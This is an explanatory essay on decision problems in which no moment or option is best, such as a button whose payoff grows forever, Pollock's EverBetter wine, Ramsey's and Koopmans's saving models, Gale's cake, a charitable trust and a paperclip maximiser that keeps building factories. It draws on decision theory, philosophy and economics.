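# When an AI agent should act if no moment is best

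## What it means for no moment to be best

Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options, usually assumes that at least one option is no worse than any other. That assumption can fail when an agent must choose when to act. Suppose a prize grows until the agent takes it, and the agent will exist forever. Whenever the agent takes the prize, it would have done better to wait longer, but if it waits forever, it gets nothing. Philosophers have encountered this problem in puzzles about immortal people, economists in models of saving, and computer scientists in the theory of agents that never stop learning.

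*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a very simple case. Each day an agent either presses a button or waits. Only the first press earns a reward, which is 1 − 1/t on day t. An agent that never presses gets 0. Rewards are not discounted for delay, so 0.5 in a century is worth as much as 0.5 tomorrow.

| Day of the press | Payoff | Gain from waiting one more day | Distance to 1 |
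|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.0091 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.000099 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

Waiting from day t to day t + 1 adds 1/t − 1/(t + 1) to the payoff, which equals 1/(t(t + 1)). This gain shrinks quickly but is always positive, so pressing a day later is always better and no day is best. The agent should clearly still press at some point, because pressing on any day after the first is better than never pressing.

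A utility function assigns a number to each possible course of events, with higher numbers for better ones. Here the courses of events are "first press on day 1", "first press on day 2" and so on, plus "no press ever", and the numbers are the payoffs. A policy is a complete plan for what the agent does in every situation it may meet. For the button, a policy is a list with "press" or "wait" for each day, which applies if the agent reaches that day without having pressed. The list includes the days after the first planned press, even though an agent that follows the plan will already have pressed by then.

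Choosing the day at random does not help. Suppose the agent gives each day some chance of a press. Delaying the whole schedule by one day improves it, because each possible press then falls on a more valuable day. The textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, which covers the general problem of when to take an action, allows such randomised rules and shows that an agent loses nothing by ignoring them.

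The same textbook describes every timing problem by a reward for stopping at each step and a separate reward for never stopping, which whoever sets up the problem has to choose. For a house seller who pays to see each new offer, the book sets the reward for never stopping at minus infinity. For a gambler who watches a fair coin and can stop at any time to collect the proportion of heads so far, it is 1/2, because the proportion approaches 1/2 if the tosses go on forever. For the button it is 0, which causes most of the difficulty.

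The horizon is how far into the future the agent counts what happens, and it is unbounded if there is no last moment that counts. If the button has a last day, say day 100, then there is a best day to press it. On day 100, pressing yields 0.99 and waiting yields 0, so the agent should press. On day 99, pressing yields about 0.9899, less than the 0.99 available the next day, so the agent should wait. The same comparison shows that it should wait on every earlier day. This procedure, called backward induction, always finds an optimal rule when the horizon is finite, as *An unexpected connection between branching processes and optimal stopping* notes for a statistician choosing among random offers. It starts from the last day, so it can't be used when the horizon is unbounded.

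The puzzle matters even though nothing real lasts forever. A finite horizon makes one day best, but that day is simply the last one, and an agent that plans to press on day 1,000 and loses the button after day 999 gets 0. Lengthening the horizon doesn't lead to a sensible answer for the endless case either. For any given day, the best plan under every long enough horizon is to wait on that day. As the horizon grows, the best plans therefore converge on never pressing, which earns nothing.

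The endless button has no maximum, the value of a best option. It does have a supremum, the smallest number that no option's value exceeds, which an option need not reach. Here the supremum is 1. Any lower number would be exceeded by some option. Day 1,001, for example, is worth more than 0.999. Researchers on general learning agents often define the "optimal value" as a supremum over policies, as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) does, and count a policy as optimal only if it attains that value in every situation. On this definition, the button has an optimal value of 1 but no optimal policy.

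Random offers can produce the same gap. Suppose an agent can look at as many offers as it likes without penalty, each drawn uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1. It can hold out for more than 0.99, which takes 100 draws on average, or for more than 0.999, which takes 1,000. The supremum is again 1. According to *An unexpected connection*, endless problems of this type have an optimal rule only if a single offer has a positive chance of equaling the supremum.

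### When a best option must exist

With finitely many options, a best one always exists. An agent can find it by comparing two options, dropping the worse, comparing the remaining one with a third, and continuing until it has considered them all. With infinitely many options, the comparisons may never end, so something else must guarantee that a best option exists. The usual guarantee is that the set of options is compact and the utility function is continuous.

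A set of options is compact if every infinite sequence of its options has an infinite part that converges to an option in the set. Days 1, 2, 3 and so on are not compact by themselves, because later and later days don't converge to any day. *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, 2015), a paper on games that may go on forever, uses the standard repair. It adds an outcome, written ∞, for the case in which nobody ever stops, which makes the set compact. Late days converge to "never" in a natural sense, since an agent that will press on day 1,000 behaves the same for the first 999 days as one that will never press.

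A utility function is continuous if, whenever options close in on a limit, their values close in on the value of that limit. Compactness and continuity together guarantee a maximum, and the argument is short enough to give:

1. Take a sequence of options whose values climb towards the supremum.
2. By compactness, part of that sequence closes in on some available option.
3. By continuity, the value of that option is the limit of the values, which is the supremum. So the option is best.

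In the button example, the values of pressing on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on climb towards 1, while the days themselves approach "never". The third step of the argument then requires "never" to be worth 1, but it is worth 0, so this step fails.

For problems that unfold over time, this requirement is called continuity at infinity, which Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger credit to Fudenberg and Levine's 1983 work. It requires that what happens very late make very little difference to the value. More precisely, for any tolerance, however small, there must be a step K such that any two courses of events that agree up to step K differ in value by less than the tolerance. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove that this is equivalent to continuity in the sense above, provided that each decision offers finitely many choices. For the button, it means that the value of pressing at time t must approach the value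 of never pressing as t grows without limit. This fails with a tolerance of 0.5, because for every K, pressing on day K + 1 and never pressing agree up to day K but differ in value by at least 0.5.

Wyeth and Hutter use the button as a warning for this reason. They want to give AIXI, an idealised learning agent, goals other than collecting reward, and they assume continuity to prove that an optimal policy exists.

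A continuous utility function guarantees a best option, but continuity isn't necessary for one. Suppose the daily payoffs stay fixed and only the payoff of never pressing changes. If that payoff is below 1, no option is best. If it is exactly 1, the utility function is continuous and never pressing is best. If it is 2, the function is discontinuous again, since the values of late presses approach 1 and then jump to 2, but never pressing is still best. A downward jump at infinity rules out a best option, while an upward jump does not. The literature on optimal stopping uses a similar condition. *Optimal Stopping Under General Dependence Conditions* (1983) relies on a 1967 theorem of Siegmund's that ties the payoff of never stopping to the level that the stopping payoffs keep approaching, however late one looks.

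An example by Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, which has an upward jump, shows a second way in which infinite problems mislead. Two players with identical payoffs take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. The payoff is −1 if they stop at step 1, 1/2 at step 2, −1/3 at step 3, 1/4 at step 4, and so on with alternating signs. If nobody ever stops, both get 1, the best outcome in the game. Suppose the first player always continues and the second always stops. Each gets 1/2, and neither can do better by changing only one decision. The second player would have to change infinitely many decisions to get 1, so checking one decision at a time misses the improvement.

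The button problem is worse than that, because a single change is enough to improve any policy. The days that the agent never expects to reach matter here. If a policy assigns "press" to infinitely many days, then on any of those days the agent would do better to wait for the next one. If it assigns "press" to only finitely many days, then after the last of them the agent would wait forever, and pressing at once would be better.

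### A button with no ceiling

If the payoff is t instead of 1 − 1/t, pressing on day 10 yields 10 and pressing on day 1,000 yields 1,000. Each day is still worse than the next, and never pressing still yields 0. The survey *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) notes that an optimal policy may not exist in cases like this, where utility has no upper bound.

From day 2 onwards, both buttons rank later days above earlier ones and put "never" at the bottom, so they can't be distinguished by ranking alone. They differ once the sizes and probabilities of the payoffs matter. An agent that presses the first button on day 100 gets within 0.01 of any payoff it could have had. With the second button, each extra day adds a full 1, and the payoffs have no ceiling. Suppose that waiting beyond day 100 carries a one-off 1 per cent risk of destroying the button. With the bounded payoff, the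 agent should press on day 100, since a 99 per cent chance of something below 1 is worth less than a sure 0.99. If the payoff is unbounded, it should take the risk and wait until at least day 102, because 99 per cent of 102 is more than 100.

Randomising is also no longer harmless, because it can make the expected payoff infinite. Suppose the agent tosses a coin until it lands heads, then presses on day 2 if that took one toss, day 4 if it took two, day 8 if it took three, and so on, doubling each time. Each possible number of tosses adds exactly 1 to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite. Delaying every press by a year would pay more however the coin falls, but the expected payoff would still be infinite, so it can't be used to rank the two plans. *Optimal Stopping and Applications* rules out such cases by assuming that the rewards never exceed some quantity with a finite expectation.

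### Three conditions that look alike

When an agent keeps putting off an action, there may be no best time to act, there may be several equally good times, or the agent's judgement of the best time may be changing as time passes. These three cases can look the same from outside.

Where no time is best, maximising selects nothing, so the agent needs some further rule if it is to act at all.

The same button can have several equally good pressing times if we add a discount factor, a number below 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step it lies in the future. With a factor of 0.99 per day, days 10 and 11 tie exactly for best, at about 0.814. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* calls this an "argmax tie" and treats the way of breaking it as irrelevant. The agent can pick any of the tied times because it loses nothing by doing so. But if an undiscounted button pays 1 on whatever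 day the agent presses it, every day ties, and the way the agent breaks the tie can matter. Choosing any day in advance is fine, but an agent that chooses afresh each morning and always favours waiting never presses the button and gets 0. The paper rules out this case by assuming bounded rewards and discount weights with a finite sum.

Having no best moment is also different from having a judgement that changes. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, study agents whose way of weighing future rewards shifts as they age, so that a plan that was best on Monday may no longer be best on Friday, even though nothing unexpected has happened. An agent is time consistent if its judgement never reverses in this way. The button agent is time consistent, because on day 1 and on day 50 alike it ranks day 51 above day 50 and day 52 above day 51. An agent that is not time consistent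 may always have a best time to act, but which time is best can change as it ages. The remedy then has to deal with the conflict between the agent's earlier and later judgements, for instance by binding, which means fixing its future choices now so that it cannot reconsider them.

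## A wine that improves every day

An ordinary fine wine improves with age for a while and then goes bad, so there is a best time to drink it. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of "EverBetter Wine", which improves forever, and asked when we should drink it. The puzzle comes from an article called "How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?" and is reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*. The usual rule is to choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the wine's owner is immortal and an unopened bottle is worth nothing, no action has the highest expected value. As with the button, acting on any day is worse than acting the day after, and never opening the bottle is worst.

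The same difficulty arises without any waiting. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) imagine that God lets you choose any finite lifespan. If a longer life is always better, no choice is best. In a forum post, *The Number Choosing Game*, a player names a finite number and receives that much utility. The player chooses only once, so the difficulty can't come from impatience or changes of mind and comes entirely from the set of options.

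The post also describes a game in which one player has an item worth 1 and the other has an item worth 2. Whoever has the lesser item can accept it, which ends the game, or swap, which gives the other player the same choice. If the opponent is sure to give in eventually, it is best to keep swapping. But suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the opponent never gives in, that otherwise the opponent may give in at any round, however late, and that an endless game is worth nothing. A player who plans to give in at some point gets, on average, 1 plus the probability that the opponent gives in first. Planning to wait longer raises this average towards 1.9, but never giving in yields only 1.8, which is 90 per cent of 2. No amount of patience is therefore best, even though neither item is worth more than 2.

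### The case against every day

Suppose the owner of the wine decides in advance when to drink it and writes "day 1,000" on the label. She knows that the wine will be better on day 1,001 and that she would lose nothing by waiting the extra day, so she has a decisive reason to write "day 1,001" instead. Whatever date she writes, she has the same reason to write the next one. If a choice is irrational whenever the chooser has a decisive reason to make a different one, every date is an irrational choice.

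Never opening the bottle is one possible course of events, and it is worth nothing because the owner never drinks the wine. This is true even though on any given day she has a better wine than the ones other owners have already drunk, and even though no final day ever comes on which she has lost.

The number game shows more exactly where the conflict lies. Each of these claims is plausible:

- A rational player may name at least one of the numbers.
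- A rational player who can have only one of two amounts must take the larger.
- If a player may choose an option from a large set, the player may also choose it from a smaller set that contains it.

They can't all be true. If a player may name 999 when every number is available, then the player may also name it when the only options are 999 and 1,000. But a player with those two options must name 1,000. The same argument works for any number. Economists call the claim about smaller sets contraction consistency, and it normally seems harmless. A diner who may reasonably order the fish from a full menu may still order it after the soup has run out.

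### A dilemma in which every choice is wrong

One response is that no choice of number is rationally permissible. If only the best option is permissible and no option is best, then no option is permissible. Philosophers call this a rational dilemma. Michael Slote, in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), devotes a chapter to such dilemmas and to "rational supererogation", which means doing better than reason requires. Supererogation is possible only if some option short of the best is permissible, which a strict maximiser denies.

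*The Number Choosing Game* argues "against the existence of perfect theoretical rationality", in the words of its subtitle. No player has an objective justification for stopping at a particular number, so on this view every possible player falls short of perfect rationality. This is less paradoxical if perfection means that nobody could have done better, because any player could have chosen a larger number.

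It is harder to accept that everyone who plays has made a mistake. Familiar dilemmas force a person to choose between evils, but here the options may all be wonderful. Someone who asks God for a million happy years has hardly made a mistake just because a million and one were available. The verdict also doesn't help the person choose, because drinking the wine on day 2, drinking it on day 1,000,000 and never drinking it would all be mistakes. A defender can add that some irrational choices are worse than others, but then only that comparison helps the person choose.

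### Pollock's case against looking for the best plan

Pollock thought that a rule under which no plan is acceptable must be wrong. In later work on designing autonomous agents, such as planetary rovers, he argued that this difficulty is common outside artificially small problems. *Against Optimality* describes an office robot that can deliver a document to either of two offices. Suppose delivering it to office 1 has the higher expected value. Delivering it to office 2 and then recharging the battery may be worth more. Delivering it to office 1 and then recharging is better still, but adding another useful task to the office 2 plan can reverse the order again. If the robot can adopt a plan only when no competing plan is better, it may never adopt one.

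Pollock defends including battery recharging in a delivery plan against the obvious objection that it is a separate matter. In Pollock's example, a truck has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. It can carry both at once, at some risk to its springs, but two trips would be better. The two-trip plan combines two separate plans, so a ban on combining plans would exclude the better plan.

Another way out is to compare only plans that cover the whole of the agent's remaining existence, since nobody can extend those. Pollock replies that no real agent could construct one. An agent that considered only 300 yes-or-no features of the world would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰. The wine raises a deeper problem, because even an agent with unlimited computing power would have no best plan for it. "Open the bottle on day 1,000" is already a complete plan for the bottle, but a plan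 to open it a day later is always better.

Pollock proposes that an agent should keep a master plan, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out, and should make any change that raises its expected value. The agent acts on the best plan it has found so far and replaces that plan if it finds a better one. In *Thinking about Acting*, Pollock says that the aim can't be a master plan with the greatest expected utility "because there may be none". His *Plans And Decisions* (2005) calls this kind of decision-making "a non-terminating process without a precise target".

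This is sensible advice for a rover, which needs time to find a better route and has to move in the meantime. It works less well for the wine. The owner can plan to drink it on day 1,000, since that is better than never drinking it. But day 2,000 is better still, so she should change the plan again. Under this rule, she drinks the wine only if the planned day arrives before she thinks of a better plan. Anyone who knows that the wine improves every day can think of one at once, so if she revises her plan whenever she sees an improvement, she never drinks it.

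### Ranking the choices without picking one

Arntzenius and colleagues stop looking for a permissible choice but still compare the options. When no option is best, they write, there is "no univocal answer" to what you should do. They reach this view while discussing Satan's Apple, their puzzle about an endless series of tempting offers, but illustrate it with the choice of a lifespan.

Their advice depends on whether utility has a ceiling. If it does, as with the button that pays 1 − 1/t, they think we can follow the vague guideline of picking a very large number, since that gets very close to the ceiling. If each year adds the same amount of utility, as each day does with the button that pays t, they think even this guideline is unavailable unless someone sets a threshold. That leaves only a ranking, in which someone who asks for one year acts better than someone who asks for none, someone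 who asks for two acts better still, and so on.

This avoids the contradiction in the number game by not sorting the numbers into permissible and impermissible. It also preserves all the information in the utility function. A player who names 3 ranks far below one who names a billion, without either being labeled irrational.

However, a ranking doesn't determine which number the player should name. For any number the player considers, it implies only that a larger one would be better, which the player already knew. The view also makes it hard to criticise someone who names 3. That person could have done much better, but so could someone who named a billion. If naming 3 is foolish in some further sense, we need a standard other than the ranking to explain why.

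### Settling for a good enough day

Satisficing means accepting an option that is good enough instead of seeking the best. The term comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it in the 1950s for decision-makers with limited abilities. As Pollock describes it in *Against Optimality*, a satisficer sets a threshold, accepts a plan that reaches it, and stays content with that plan even if a better one turns up. Pollock considers this contentment a fault and says the better plan should replace the old one. But it helps when a wine improves every day, because a satisficer will eventually drink the wine instead of always waiting for it to get better.

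Simon's reason for satisficing doesn't apply to the wine. A threshold can save a busy person from having to find and compare every option, but the owner of the bottle already knows how the days compare. She needs the stronger thesis that it can be rational to take less than the best even when something better is plainly available. In his Tanner Lectures, *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, Slote challenges the usual assumption that a rational person choosing only for herself must maximise, and argues that she may seek less than the best. On this view, she may drink the wine on any day when it is good enough. The thesis needn't single out one day, because it is about what reason allows.

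A second forum post, *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, objects that this makes rationality depend oddly on the other options. An agent that takes 999 when it could have a million is clearly irrational. Yet if the number game requires only that the agent stop somewhere, taking 999 becomes rational once we add more options.

A satisficer might say that if 999 really is enough, the agent may take it both in the choice between two amounts and in the full game. This rejects the claim that one must take the larger of two amounts, and many people will find that unacceptable when the difference is 999,001 units of everything the agent cares about. A more cautious satisficer says that we must take the best option when there is one and may settle for a good enough option only when there isn't. This violates contraction consistency, but it can be defended because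 an agent who takes 999 in the choice between two amounts passes over an option that nothing beats, while in the full game every alternative to 999 is also beaten by some other option.

We still have to decide what counts as good enough. The numbers in a utility function have no fixed unit. Multiplying them all by ten leaves every preference unchanged, including preferences between gambles, but turns a threshold of 900 into one of 9,000. If utility has a ceiling, we can instead set the threshold as a fraction of the distance from the worst outcome to the ceiling, because that fraction doesn't depend on the unit. We could then require 99 per cent, although choosing 99 over 98 is still a matter of judgement. Without a ceiling there is no such fraction, because utilities of 3 and a billion both fall infinitely short.

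The satisficer can look for a standard outside the utility function. For example, the owner might want a wine good enough for her daughter's wedding. But if the wedding matters to her, it should already affect the value she puts on each day, and she may then have a best day. If the utility function counts everything that matters to her, it is hard to see why she should follow any further standard.

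Bradley (2006) raises a different problem in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, arguing that every satisficing version of consequentialism, the ethical view that acts should be judged by their outcomes, permits people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Similarly, if the wine is good enough on day 1,000, its owner may apparently open it that day just to stop a friend from keeping it until day 2,000. The objection has less force against simply settling for day 1,000, because drinking the wine on any day prevents every better outcome that waiting could have brought, and the only way to avoid that is never to drink it.

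### Denying that the problem exists

Some people reply that nobody could have such an objective. They argue that whatever the owner does shows what she really wanted. If she drinks the wine on day 1,000, then day 1,000 was best by her own standards. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed preferences".

A single choice reveals too little for this argument to work. We could ask the owner, just before she opens the bottle, whether she would rather have chosen day 1,001 at the start. If she says yes, day 1,000 wasn't her favourite day, even though she picked it. The argument also doesn't help someone who is still deciding, since it would justify any decision. And a programmer can write "later is better, never is worst" into a machine before it has done anything, so the objective can exist without any behaviour.

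Others reply that real resources are finite, so the puzzle disappears once we find the limit. Costs often do produce a best day. If the wine's quality on day t is 1 − 1/t and storage costs 0.0001 a day, the owner should open it on day 100, because from then on each extra day adds less than it costs. But the cost has to be large enough compared with the benefit. If the quality is t and storage costs 0.5 a day, there is still no best day, because every day of waiting brings a net gain of 0.5.

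A limit may also exist without the agent knowing where it is. Pollock (2000) argues in *Locally Global Planning* that any cutoff date for a real agent's plans would be arbitrary. The agent might survive past any given date, and what happens afterwards may be important enough to decide which plan is better.

Even when finite resources guarantee that a best option exists, they don't guarantee that anyone can find it. Suppose the player in the number game is a computer program of at most a million bits. There are only finitely many such programs, so among those that eventually print a number, one prints the largest and is the best player. But no general method can identify the best program for every size limit, because it would have to work out which programs ever finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

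Arntzenius and colleagues call barring infinitely many options from decision theory a "craven line of retreat" and would consider it only as a last resort. They would also prefer not to require that utility have a ceiling, because some preferences that seem perfectly coherent would violate that requirement. Finite resources may mean that we will never own a bottle of EverBetter wine, but that doesn't settle what its owner should do.

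### What makes the owner open the bottle

Even if any day after the first thousand is acceptable, something still has to make the owner open the bottle on a particular day. Arntzenius and colleagues treat this as a separate puzzle about motivation and compare it to Buridan's ass, a hypothetical donkey standing between two equally attractive bales of hay. They point out that a real donkey would go to one of them rather than die of indecision. Similarly, a person whom God offers any finite lifespan will name some number, perhaps because it is round or comes to mind first. Philosophers sometimes call this picking, as opposed to choosing for a reason.

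The comparison explains how someone could act without a decisive reason, but the owner of the wine loses something whichever day they pick, because a later day would have been better, while the ass loses nothing by going to the left-hand bale. A coin toss would also give the two bales equal chances, but no lottery can do this for infinitely many days. If each day had the same positive chance, the chances would add up to more than 1, and if each had no chance, they would add up to 0. Someone therefore has to decide which days the lottery will favour.

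Picking also requires a way of acting that doesn't wait for the comparisons to finish. People may act out of thirst, habit or boredom. A program has no such prompt if its only rule is to open the bottle when it finds a day that no other day beats, so it will compare days forever and never open the bottle.

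## An investor that never spends

Money an investor doesn't spend today earns a return. Suppose an investor's capital doubles every period, and the investor can only spend it all at once. One unit becomes 2ⁿ units after n periods. If utility equals the amount spent, spending in period 10 yields 1,024, spending in period 11 yields 2,048, and never spending yields 0. Like the owner of Pollock's wine, the investor always does better by waiting another period but gets nothing by waiting forever.

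Economists ran into this difficulty when they asked how much of its income a country should save for later generations.

### Why Ramsey's community does spend

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Frank Ramsey (1928) imagined a community that lasts forever with a constant population. No disaster destroys its savings, and no later generation selfishly consumes them. Ramsey gave enjoyment in the distant future the same weight as enjoyment now because he considered discounting it "ethically indefensible".

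Without discounting, total utility is usually infinite. A community that enjoys 5 units of utility every year and one that enjoys 6 both have an infinite total, although the second is better off. Ramsey avoided this problem by assuming that enjoyment per year has a ceiling, which he called "Bliss", and looking for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from it over all years. That total is finite if the community approaches Bliss quickly enough.

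Under the best plan, the amount saved multiplied by the value of one more pound of spending equals the current shortfall from Bliss. In Ramsey's illustration, a family has £500 a year and Bliss is a utility of 8. Spending £200 a year gives a utility of 3, which is 5 short of Bliss. An extra pound of spending at that level is worth about 1/60, and 300 times 1/60 is 5, so the family should save the remaining £300.

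Ramsey credits the economist John Maynard Keynes with an intuitive explanation. If the family saves one pound less this year, it reaches every later stage of its progress 1/300 of a year late. That delay reduces its total utility by 5/300, or 1/60, which is exactly the utility the family gains by spending the extra pound now.

Ramsey allowed that the community might approach Bliss forever without reaching it, so an unreachable ceiling doesn't always rule out a best plan. The button's reward of 1 − 1/t also has an unreachable ceiling, but the agent collects it only once, so the only drawback of waiting another day is the delay, which the agent doesn't mind. Ramsey's family gets some enjoyment every year, and a year of going without permanently adds to its total shortfall.

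The ceiling does matter, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) takes values from economists' studies of climate change and applies them to a model in which capital earns 5 per cent a year. William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern both assumed that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility has no ceiling. The best plan saves 40 per cent of output with Nordhaus's discount rate of 3 per cent a year, and 98 per cent with Stern's rate of 0.1 per cent.

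In this model, the share left to consume is the discount rate divided by the return on capital. Cutting the discount rate from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent reduces that share from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. At a rate of zero, the formula leaves nothing to consume in any year, which is the worst possible plan. William Cline also used a rate of zero, but he assumed that extra consumption loses value faster as people grow richer, so utility has an upper limit. The best plan then saves 67 per cent and leaves 33 per cent to consume each year.

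### A cake that nobody should finish

Growth isn't essential to the problem. The encyclopedia attributes to the mathematician David Gale an example in which people live forever on a single cake that never spoils and never grows. Suppose that each day's utility is the square root of the amount eaten, so that a slice four times as large is only twice as good. Dividing the cake evenly over more days then raises the total:

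| Days | Slice each day | Utility each day | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1/100 | 1/10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1/10,000 | 1/100 | 100 |

The total over n days is n times √(1/n), or √n, which grows without limit as n increases. The slice on any given day shrinks towards zero, so the plans converge on eating no cake at all, which has a total of 0. Continuity at infinity fails here, as it does for the button.

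Uneven slices don't help. If one day's slice is 0.09 of the cake and another's is 0.01, their utilities add up to 0.4, while eating 0.05 on each of the two days gives about 0.447. Evening out unequal slices improves any plan in this way, so a best plan would have to serve the same slice every day forever. With a finite cake, that slice would have to be zero.

Ramsey's method doesn't help the cake eaters. Their slices must eventually shrink toward zero, so every plan's total shortfall from any fixed level of daily enjoyment above zero is infinite.

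### Comparing plans by their running totals

Some plans for the cake even have infinite total utility. For example, let the slice on day k be proportional to 1/k², scaled so that the slices add up to one cake. The utilities are then proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. Many plans have infinite totals, so we can't choose among them by comparing totals.

In 1965 the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed comparing plans by their running totals instead, a method now known as the overtaking criterion. One plan is better than another if, from some date onwards, its running total stays higher. The four-day cake plan has a total of 2 by the end of day 4, when the hundred-day plan has only 0.4. But the hundred-day plan catches up on day 20 and stays ahead from day 21, so it is the better plan.

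The criterion can also compare two plans with infinite totals. Replacing two unequal slices with two equal ones puts the new plan ahead by a fixed amount from the later of those two days onwards. So every plan that serves any cake can still be improved.

For the investor, a plan to spend in period 10 has a running total of 0 before that period and 1,024 from then on. A plan to spend in period 11 has a running total of 2,048 from period 11 on, so it overtakes the first plan. Both overtake never spending, which stays at 0. The criterion therefore ranks all the investor's plans, and never spending is the worst of them, but there is no best plan.

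Ranking plans by which running total eventually stays ahead doesn't work for every pair. Suppose one plan pays 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, while another pays 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. Their running totals are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6. The lead switches every period, so neither plan stays ahead for good.

A single number for each plan would let us compare every pair. But the encyclopedia describes a result that limits such numbers, which Peter Diamond published in 1965 and attributed to Menahem Yaari. Suppose the number must rise whenever one generation gains and no other loses, and must change only slightly when the generations' utilities change slightly. Any such measure has to give later generations less weight, so treating all generations equally requires giving up one of those two conditions.

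### The splurge that is always too early

Ramsey had assumed a constant population. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* (1965), the economist Tjalling Koopmans assumed that it grows at a steady rate forever and asked whether there was still a best plan without discounting.

Whether a best plan exists depends on how we count people. If we add up the utility of an average person in each year, there is a best plan, and it moves towards economists' golden rule, the highest consumption per head that the economy can sustain indefinitely. If we multiply each year's utility by the number of people alive, so that every person counts equally, there is no best plan. Later years have more people and so carry more weight, which has the same effect as a negative discount rate.

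With this weighting, people can save more than the golden rule requires and let a later generation consume the extra capital all at once. If that generation instead invests enough to keep capital per head constant, a larger population can later consume the same extra amount per head. When the population grows by 2 per cent a year, a delay of 35 years roughly doubles the number of people who benefit. Koopmans writes that "it will always increase utility to delay still further" the time at which people benefit from their saving.

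In *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model* (2005), the economist Leslie Shiell quotes Koopmans's later name for this, "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Shiell proves the result by giving the economy a final date and then making that date later and later. Under the best plan for any final date, people save at first and have consumed all the capital by the end. The later the date, the less the first generation consumes, and in the limit everyone saves everything.

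Koopmans concluded that we can't settle our ethical principles before looking at the economy. If we choose them without regard to what is feasible, we may end up searching for "a nonexistent optimum". He thought that in this case an open-ended future imposes "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought".

Shiell tries to keep equal weight for every person by adding a requirement that consumption never fall. This rules out splurges, because consumption falls when a splurge ends. A best plan then exists, and it leads to the golden rule. But the requirement also bans plans that the original objective ranks higher. Shiell accepts this, arguing that people value sustainability for its own sake and that the original objective left it out. Someone who doesn't value sustainability for its own sake has no reason to accept the ban, apart from wanting the problem to have a solution.

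### A charity that always gives later

Cliff Landesman's *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?* (1995) gives a more everyday version of the problem. A trust will spend all its money on fighting famine and poverty when its trustees close it, and until then the money grows somewhat faster than famine and poverty do. If the fund grows by 5 per cent a year and the cost of helping one person rises by 3 per cent, the trust can help about 1.9 per cent more people for each year it waits. A fund that could help 1,000 people today could help about 2,000 in 36 years. Trustees who want to help as many people as possible, and who don't mind when, should always wait another year.

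Real trustees have reasons to stop sooner. *The philanthropist's paradox*, a forum post, mentions that the best opportunities may be available now, that the Earth might be destroyed, and that people who postpone giving may never make themselves do it. It sets these reasons aside to study the pure case, and suggests that the fund will eventually be large enough to solve all the world's problems, so that further growth has no value. This is a ceiling that the trust actually reaches, like the £5,000 income at which Ramsey's family attains Bliss. But the trust will never reach it if the cost of solving those problems keeps growing faster than the fund.

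Another reason is that help can earn a return. A child who gets enough to eat may grow up to support others. If such benefits compound faster than the trust's investments, the trustees should give now, even though they value the future as much as the present.

### The paperclip maker that only builds factories

The same reasoning appears in forum discussions of the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. At each step, the AI can make paperclips or improve its ability to make them later. Improving its ability leads to more paperclips in the long run, so it does that first. The same argument applies at every later step, so the AI keeps improving its ability forever and never makes a paperclip.

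Suppose the AI starts with one factory, and in each step a factory can either make one paperclip or build a copy of itself. If every factory copies itself for 10 steps, the AI has 1,024 factories and can then make 1,024 paperclips per step. Copying for 11 steps gives it 2,048 factories. The second plan starts production one step later, but after two steps of production it has made more paperclips in total, and it stays ahead. Switching to production later always yields more paperclips eventually, but never switching yields none.

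The AI can also do both at once. If half its factories make paperclips and the other half copy themselves, it makes infinitely many paperclips while its capacity grows by 50 per cent per step. Using only a hundredth of the factories for paperclips would eventually produce more, and using a thousandth would eventually produce more still. Again no share is best, though zero is the worst, so the AI has no best plan. It makes no paperclips only if it also decides step by step and chooses to build every time.

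The argument also assumes that growth never ends, though it can slow. With an endless future, even an improvement that adds one paperclip a year eventually makes up for whatever production the AI gave up for it. But if the AI runs out of material for new factories and can't improve the old ones, it has nothing left to invest in and should start production.

The other two assumptions are that the AI doesn't discount later paperclips and that it can't lose its factories while it waits. Since capacity doubles at each step, without these assumptions immediate production is best only if discounting and risk together more than halve a paperclip's expected value with each step of delay.

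A last day also changes the answer. The Alignment Forum's entry *Paperclip maximizer* defines the AI's goal as the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If that lifetime is finite, a best plan exists. In a universe of 10 steps, an AI that cares only about the number of paperclips should build factories for 8 or 9 steps and then make 512 paperclips. If each paperclip counts once for every step in which it exists, including the step in which it is made, the AI should start earlier, after 7 or 8 steps. In a universe of a million steps, it would still make paperclips only in the last two or three, and until then it would behave exactly like an AI that never makes any.

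The computer scientist Venkat Arun describes a different way paperclip production could die out. Suppose no central authority controls the machines, and some put slightly more energy into copying themselves and slightly less into making paperclips. Those machines would multiply faster and eventually dominate through natural selection, even if every machine started with a good plan for when to make paperclips.

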